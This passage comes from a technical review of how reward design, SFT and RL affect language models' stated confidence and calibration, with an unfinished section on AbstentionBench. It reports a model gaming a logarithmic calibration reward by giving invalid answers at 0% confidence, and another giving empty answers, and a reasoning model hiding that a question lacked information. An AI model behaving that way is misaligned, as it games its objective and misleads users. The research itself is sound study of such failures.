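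The model even appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the other tests, because it happened to get about 90% of those questions right.

A similar run on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On tests outside mathematics, ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

Even before correctness-only training, however, the base model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was only 0.54), so there was little useful information to lose. Damani and colleagues also repeated the HotpotQA run with Qwen3-8B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Its ECE hardly changed, going from 0.34 to 0.36 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 elsewhere.

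Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 in the correctness-only model, compared with 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. These probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. They were also less useful on the other tests (AUROC 0.60) and in the model trained on mathematics (0.52 on mathematics). There is no figure for the base model's token probabilities, so it is unclear whether training made that signal worse.

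### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used the reward

R = z − (q − z)².

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores -0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores -0.01.

One might worry that a model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, to avoid the calibration penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

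p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. That average is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and calibration, at least for a model that reaches the optimum.

The proof fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. A model that reports its true confidence p in its answer then gets an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0, falls to −0.31 at about p = 0.27 and becomes positive only above about p = 0.65. If the model's best answer is 60% likely to be right, giving it yields −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence yields zero. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh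 it. A bounded proper score avoids this problem if the bonus is large enough.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. It learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time when trained with the logarithmic reward, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. Its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE 0.02 with the Brier reward. The logarithmic reward didn't have this effect on HotpotQA, where the model could answer more of the questions. Accuracy there was 59.5% and ECE 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier reward.

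The Brier reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with correctness-only training. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward, and the rest came from a prompt instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same prompt lowered the correctness-only model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model's ECE was still only 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

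On the other tests, an ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question from these tests, the model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%. The AUROC of 0.68 is perhaps more important, because a model could lower its ECE just by being less confident about everything.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

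Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence during training. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They define token-probability confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. That product would be close to zero for a long solution, so these figures must have been calculated another way.

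The results over five mathematics tests are easier to interpret:

| Signal | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

For both signals, ECE fell as accuracy rose, while AUROC got worse. Ma and colleagues emphasise that their overconfidence-only variant of ECE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability, but it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their own formula, this variant can't be larger than ECE, which was 0.248 for token probability, so they must have calculated it differently. The decline in AUROC is therefore better evidence of damage.

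Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and gives higher confidence to its correct responses. The size of the conflict depends on the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is close to zero in a model that states nearly the same confidence every time. The proposition therefore predicts almost no conflict in the most extreme cases of overconfidence.

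The proposed remedy, DCPO, has the model write its solution first and its confidence afterwards, with a separate reward for each part. Solution tokens receive a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. Confidence tokens receive a higher reward the closer the stated confidence is to a target. The target is a weighted average of this response's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group. Each reward directly affects only the tokens in its own part.

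DCPO's confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper score. Suppose six of eight responses are right and the target's two components have equal weight. The target is then 87.5% for right responses and 37.5% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart gets the highest reward by always stating 87.5%, the more common target. Its true chance of being right is 75%. DCPO still worked well in practice, with an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8% over the five tests, compared with 0.258 and 57.3% without the separation.

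Damani and colleagues had tried something similar with their model trained only for correctness, applying a Brier reward to just the tokens of its uncertainty analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.08 and accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53, so separating the rewards protected accuracy in this experiment without teaching the model to recognise its errors. When they applied the same calibration reward to the whole response, with no reward for correctness, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

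### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues report that the combined Brier reward reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, whereas Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA or mathematics. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. The Brier-trained model was also less accurate on AIME 2025, but more accurate than the GRPO model on the other three mathematics tests when both models' answers included a confidence estimate. Its average over all five was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Accuracy fell more consistently on programming problems, from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 27.8% to 24.8% on another.

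The form of the reward may explain worse performance on hard problems. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is 1.9 at 95% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward by solving them. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small reward differences within a group.

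An independent comparison found no cost. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with all three rewards and tested it on eight mathematics datasets and eight others:

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
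| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Combined Brier reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |

The Brier reward gave the highest accuracy on mathematics, and separating the rewards had no clear advantage overall. Any loss of accuracy may therefore depend on the details of a training run, and these results don't suggest that good calibration requires one. Correctness-only training again lowered ECE on the subject used for training and raised it elsewhere. AUROC changed only slightly, so this model's stated confidence remained much more informative than that of the correctness-only model in the HotpotQA experiment.

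### Stated confidence that starts near the top

Training with calibration rewards relies on the model stating different levels of confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and even for wrong answers they were mostly clustered at a few high values.

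Reinforcement learning changes such a habit slowly because the model rarely samples the confidence value that would earn a higher reward. For each value, the gradient is the probability of stating it multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a type of problem, but states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other one. The average Brier penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.63 for stating 95%. The gradient toward stating 30% is then 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large.

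The model's confidence remained concentrated after training with the Brier reward. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues write that AUROC didn't improve during this training, but in their test results it rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics. The concentration of confidence seems to limit the model's learning but not prevent it.

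The starting model may matter too. In the original HotpotQA experiment, the Brier-trained model gave confidence values across the full range, many of them between 40% and 80%. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only to 0.23 and AUROC rose only to 0.58. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Wang and colleagues tried to widen the range by adding a stage of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each problem and gave each response a target confidence halfway between its own correctness (0% or 100%) and the success rate on that problem. If 30 of the 50 were correct, the correct ones got a target of 80% and the incorrect ones 30%. The training set had equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learned to state the target for every response, but to imitate the reasoning only in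 the correct ones.

With this preparation, the Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on the other tests. AUROC also rose, to 0.863 and 0.713. The preparation improved calibration with four other reward methods too. The SFT stage alone lowered ECE considerably, but it reduced AUROC on the other tests from 0.657 to 0.612, so the AUROC gain on those tests came during reinforcement learning.

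### The same data with different losses

It is hard to tell whether SFT preserves calibration better than reward training when the two use different examples. *Know When You're Wrong* avoided this problem by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same seven tasks. It measured the probabilities of the answer labels or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

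The results for SFT and DPO appeared earlier. GRPO raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.6%, lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.135 and barely changed AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but on average neither ECE nor AUROC got worse. SFT improved both much more.

The training data included examples of the model judging its own answers, so the comparison is a good test of the loss functions but a poor guide to ordinary SFT. With cross-entropy, the model learned how often "Yes" was correct. With GRPO, it received a reward of 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one, so it could maximize its expected reward by saying "Yes" whenever its answer was more than 50% likely to be right.

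The researchers sorted the trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the GRPO model's fifth group, 44% of the answers were right, but average confidence was only 1%. In the sixth, 67% were right and average confidence was 96%. The corresponding SFT groups were 44% and 64% accurate, with average confidences of 46% and 64%. Training with a right-or-wrong reward thus pushed the model's confidence too far toward both extremes, leaving it underconfident on the less accurate half of its answers.

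SFT on ordinary task data can also change how well confidence scores rank a model's outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores, based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples, on six models fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension or grade-school mathematics. It measured whether discarding low-confidence outputs raised average quality, which, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores order the outputs. Of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, 112 got worse after SFT (43 of them statistically significantly) and 104 got better (47 significantly).

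This nearly even split may be an artefact, because the paper seems not to have reversed the sign of scores that measure uncertainty. Average token probability and average token entropy usually changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions, for example by +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on reading comprehension. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so the two scores should have improved or worsened together. Taken alone, average token probability improved in 13 of its 18 combinations and worsened in five, four of them on mathematics. The large changes still support the paper's advice to retest confidence scores after fine-tuning, but the evidence that SFT harms them as often as it helps is weak.

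### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's token probabilities can be informative at one point in a solution and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems in three ways:

- SFT on correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model;
- GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward;
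- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

They measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a single next token. Before the model reasoned, they used this score for the first token to predict whether its most common answer over many samples would be correct. After it reasoned, they averaged the score over each complete solution, kept the 10% of solutions with the highest averages, and took the most common answer among those.

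| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, the model's confidence before reasoning predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.320, yet GRPO was the only one of the three methods after which confidence helped to select answers. The score was still informative, because the model was more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.68, higher than for any other version. Solutions often open with a phrase such as "To solve", so the probability of the first token may reflect how the model begins solutions to different kinds of problem more than any estimate of success.

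The GRPO model's confidence was similar in right and wrong solutions early in its reasoning, then diverged once it had committed to an approach. After SFT, confidence was higher in right solutions almost throughout, so stopping low-confidence solutions early raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9% when the model used only 30% of the original tokens. After on-policy distillation, confidence became higher in wrong solutions than in right ones toward the end.

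These results complicate the claim that correctness rewards destroy uncertainty. The GRPO model ranked its finished solutions better than the original model did, although most of the improvement came from two AIME tests of 30 problems each. Li, Du and colleagues didn't measure calibration error or stated confidence, and the score isn't on a scale where 70% should mean 70% accuracy.

### Limiting drift from the starting model

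RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but many recent methods for training reasoning omit it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, tested the penalty's effect by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with GRPO. They then measured calibration on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, using agreement among ten samples. The mathematics column counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

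| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| GRPO, CARE penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

Without a penalty, ECE doubled. The ordinary penalty prevented most of that increase but halved the gain in mathematics. The CARE penalty kept nearly all of the gain with only slightly worse calibration. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.089 before training and, after training, 0.145 without a penalty, 0.095 with the ordinary penalty and 0.086 with CARE. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

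CARE compares the tuned model with a mixture of itself and the starting model. In the earlier notation, the penalty for a token is

log(π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀)),

where α is 0.8. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. The ordinary penalty is log(0.9/0.001), or 6.8, while the CARE penalty is only 0.22 and can never exceed log(1/0.8), which is also about 0.22. The model can therefore adopt reasoning steps that the starting model considered very unlikely. The gradient still strongly resists large *reductions* in a token's probability.

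To see which part of GRPO worsened calibration, the researchers also trained one model only on its right responses and another only on its wrong ones, without a penalty. Rewarding right responses raised ECE to 0.19 and made the model overconfident. Penalising wrong responses raised it to 0.242, and the model gave many right answers with low confidence. This model also got worse at mathematics, solving 29% of the problems.

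Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the harm from ordinary GRPO mainly to a collapse in entropy, which makes the model overconfident. But much of the miscalibration could come from lost factual accuracy, without any rise in confidence. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points, while ECE rose by only 10.8. ECE would have risen at least that much if the model's samples had agreed as often as before but been right less often. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 15.2 points and ECE rose by 5.6.

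Results with the CARE penalty fit this reading. In the earlier example, where tuning raises an answer's probability from 60% to 98.8%, the ordinary divergence is 0.45 and the CARE version is only 0.06, so CARE hardly discourages certainty. It still kept calibration close to the base model's and preserved most of the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA.

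## Comparisons of stated confidence in reasoning and non-reasoning models

In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, a model rewarded only for correct answers became almost certain of everything it wrote. One might therefore expect released reasoning models to be badly overconfident. Yet in most direct comparisons their stated confidence is more accurate than that of instruction-tuned models. The fullest evidence comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, who tested six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters:

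- R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ, compared with Qwen2.5-Instruct;
- GLM-Z1, compared with GLM-4;
- EXAONE-Deep, compared with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct;
- Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode, compared with the same model in its "non-thinking" mode.

The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions. The other four sets were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice exams. Every model was prompted to reason step by step, assess its confidence and choose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

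Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence ranges for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, although it rarely went below 55%.

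The count of 33 is one too high. It holds for the Brier score and AUROC, but R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094), which makes a fourth exception. The main results for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are also identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error. With both models excluded, the reasoning model still does better on all three measures in 20 of 24 combinations.

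### Which parts of the reasoning matter

Yoon and colleagues cut off each model's reasoning at ten equally spaced points and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure as they completed more of their reasoning. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning.

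The researchers then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen, mostly with the help of GPT-4.1, and had the model answer again:

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
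| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened the confidence estimates most, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that this exploration is the main source of the improvement. However, the edit kept only text that supported the final answer, and in their published example it also removed the hedges, so the missing hedges may explain some of the rise in ECE. The lower AUROC is better evidence for their conclusion, because removing hedges alone raised AUROC.

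Instruction-tuned models also improved when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. Without further training, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA, equal to GLM-Z1's, and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, lower than GLM-Z1's. The other two models gained less. These gains were measured against a two-turn prompt that generally worked worse than the one in the main comparison. For example, Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA rose from 0.658 to 0.696, but it had been 0.720 with the main prompt.

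### Reasoning at answer time and reasoning training

These experiments suggest that the improvement comes from the text a model writes before answering, not from better-calibrated weights. Qwen3 allows a direct test because its thinking and non-thinking modes share weights. The main Qwen3 results are doubtful, but Yoon and colleagues also tested the model with confidence expressed only in words, and those results are not duplicates. In that test, thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, and raised AUROC by about 0.11 on both.

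Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a similar effect in DeepSeek R1-32B. The model was regularly overconfident when it gave its answer and confidence immediately. Its stated confidence became much more useful when they forced it to reason at length first, even on simple factual questions. A second model that saw only the reasoning gave very similar confidences, so the stated number may be a summary of the alternatives in the text that any reader could make.

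Reasoning training might worsen the confidence a model states without reasoning. Answering that way, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.365 on NonambigQA, where lower is better. Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 0.303 with its usual short reasoning and did better without it. If training caused this difference, the distilled model's reasoning compensates for a weakness in its weights. But this is only one pair of models, and the distilled model was also less accurate without reasoning and had little training in answering that way.

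### Reasoning models that remain overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini for a confidence from 0 to 100 on five question sets. Stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. Calibration was good on two older exams where accuracy exceeded 90%, and poor on SimpleQA, where every model got less than 40% right. Gemini's accuracy and expected calibration error had a correlation of −1 across the question sets, which would be expected if its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Claude was the best calibrated overall, with a correlation of −0.69.

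This is compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, because Mei and colleagues tested no instruction-tuned models, and a reasoning model can be overconfident but still less so than its non-reasoning counterpart. Mei and colleagues do contrast their results with the ECE of GPT-4's base version, but that figure was calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters, not from stated confidence.

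Mei and colleagues also varied how much o3-mini and Claude reasoned. On GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so extra reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, but they report no AUROC that would settle this.

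Mei and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues saw as reasoning progressed. But Yoon and colleagues truncated reasoning that the model had already finished, while Mei and colleagues asked for more reasoning from the start. When Yoon and colleagues extended finished reasoning by appending "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either. Perhaps a model benefits from considering the main alternatives once and after that mostly generates arguments for the answer it has chosen, though neither study tests this explanation.

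*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that larger reasoning budgets increased overconfidence. The models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, so the result is weaker evidence about models' confidence in their own answers. Access to search helped far more than reasoning. Models with search were 89.3% accurate, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models without it.

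Asking a model to criticise its reasoning can reduce overconfidence. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On one chemistry question, o3-mini had given a wrong answer with 95% confidence. It again gave 95% when asked neutrally to review the reasoning, but 75% and 80% when asked to find flaws. Across three sets of hard questions, asking them to find flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

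### Long scientific answers

In the largest of these studies, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from seven instruction-tuned and five reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct.

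Müller and colleagues found no visible relationship between stated confidence and accuracy in the instruction-tuned models they tested. Stated confidence tracked accuracy slightly better in the reasoning models, most notably in OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the two hardest question sets. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better, but by a much larger margin. One possible reason for the different results is that Müller and colleagues asked for confidence only after the answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues had the models assess their confidence as part of their reasoning. Müller and colleagues' summary measure is also rough. It correlates confidence with accuracy across bins, and a bin with a handful of answers counts as much as one with thousands.

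In both reasoning and non-reasoning models, sampling agreement was the only one of the four signals that was well calibrated. The variation in the models' sampled answers therefore still reflected their uncertainty, even where their stated confidence didn't.

### One pair of models on six tests

Differences between models can't explain all the disagreement, because two studies tested the same pair. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, both compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table combines their results. The first four rows come from Yoon and colleagues, who also repeated their factual tests with confidence stated as a plain number instead of a range.

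| Test | Confidence given as | Accuracy, instruct | Accuracy, distilled | ECE, instruct | ECE, distilled | AUROC, instruct | AUROC, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Range | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 72.0% | 72.1% | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | Range | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 52.4% | 47.7% | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
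| FreshQA | Number | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.732 | 0.769 |
| SimpleQA | Number | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| GPQA | Number | 39.4% | 62.6% | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.603 | 0.798 |
| AIME | Number | 9.7% | 65.7% | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.695 | 0.813 |

The distilled model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better on every test except SimpleQA, where the two models are about equal. Its advantage in ECE is much less stable and disappears on NonambigQA when the model states its confidence as a number instead of a range. The same happened with the GLM and Qwen3 pairs, while EXAONE-Deep kept a small advantage over EXAONE-3.5-Instruct (ECE of 0.330 against 0.357). Across the four pairs and two factual question sets, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight cases. Its better separation of correct from incorrect answers is therefore well established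 for factual questions of moderate difficulty, but its advantage in ECE depends on how the model is asked to state its confidence.

Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. On SimpleQA, the distilled model's accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 77%. On TriviaQA, its average confidence when choosing ranges was between 68% and 77%. This is nearly right for TriviaQA, where it answers 73% of the questions correctly, but a similar level is far too high for SimpleQA, where it answers only 7% correctly. On AIME, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points and ECE fell by 51. The higher accuracy could account for the lower ECE, so the lower ECE isn't evidence that the distilled model was more cautious, although the higher AUROC does show a real improvement.

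The factual comparison by Zeng and colleagues is somewhat unfair to the distilled model, because each model was scored only on the questions it answered. The instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 questions on SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, while the distilled model declined only 76. The distilled model's ECE therefore includes many questions that the instruction-tuned model declined, which were probably harder. But declining is also a useful way to express uncertainty, and neither ECE nor AUROC measures the distilled model's loss of it.

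Zeng and colleagues also tested two models that had received further reinforcement learning after distillation, one on code and the other on mathematics. ECE fell in all 12 comparisons with the distilled versions, and AUROC rose in nine. On AIME, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93 even though its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3%. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't always make stated confidence less reliable. Damani and colleagues found a different outcome, possibly because their model hadn't first learned to imitate long, exploratory reasoning, but nobody has varied that factor alone.

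Reasoning improves calibration most when a model can work out its chance of being right. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and six chat models 0.150, although their guesses were about equally good. The chat group included older and smaller models, but the gap was also wide between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (0.031) and its chat model V3 (0.124), which are more closely matched.

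A model can't use this kind of calculation to check whether it has remembered an obscure fact correctly. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, and suggests that such questions leave little to reason about. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of the reasoning model Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another. But Yoon and colleagues found an advantage for reasoning models on TriviaQA, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

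### The missing base models

In these studies, reasoning models are often better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones, but earlier tuning may have damaged the instruction-tuned models' calibration. Because none of the studies measured the stated confidence of base models, they can't show whether reasoning models regain the base model's calibration. R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct are also separate adaptations of the same base model, so comparing them doesn't show how reasoning training changes a single model.

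Müller and colleagues did include base models in a separate test of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning models gave mixed results. Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 spread their probability over several options and were about as well calibrated as base models, or better. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. The results cluster by company, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods are responsible, but they couldn't test this because the developers have not published the details. Magistral's result is also hard to interpret because its reasoning often failed to end, and the researchers had to cut it off and insert a sentence telling it to answer.

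As the first section explained, token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than calibrated token probabilities did in four of seven tests of reasoning models. A fair comparison with base models would therefore have to use stated confidence or sampling agreement, with the same questions and prompts at every stage of training.

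## Tests of abstention on unanswerable questions

The distilled reasoning model tested by Zeng and colleagues rarely declined a factual question. Calibration measures don't reflect this because they cover only the questions a model answers. Zeng and colleagues used questions that had answers, but Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench mainly to test models on unanswerable ones. OpenAI and several research groups have since run newer models on it.

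### Questions with the context removed

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing ones, kept 16 that cover general subjects, and added four on mathematics and science. Together they cover the six reasons to abstain listed in the first section. One question asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and another asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. (OLMo 7B, a small model, replied that he began it in 1938.)

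The paper's count of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions seems to include the answerable ones that the datasets contain for comparison. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable.

For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers selected problems with context followed by a question. They kept each original and added a copy without the context. One copy contains only the question of how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The options are 12√2, 6√2, 4√2 and 1/(2√2) metres per second.

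Let L be the length of the ladder and v the speed at which its foot slides away from the wall. By Pythagoras, the foot is √(L² − 9) metres from the wall when the top is at 3 metres, and the top is then falling at

v√(L² − 9) / 3.

The answer depends on the ladder's length, L, and the speed of its foot, v, and the question includes neither. If the ladder is 9 metres long, the speed is 2√2 × v, so the correct answer is 4√2 if the foot moves at 2 metres per second and 6√2 if it moves at 3.

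The reasoning model s1.1 wrote early in its reasoning that the length was missing, and later that the rate was missing too. It tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres, then attempted to work backwards from the answer options. It wrote that 6√2 would be a very high speed, but gave 6√2 as its final answer without mentioning the missing information.

### Size, accuracy and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives averages over the datasets for 11 of them. Accuracy counts only the answerable questions.

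| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.50 | 0.49 |
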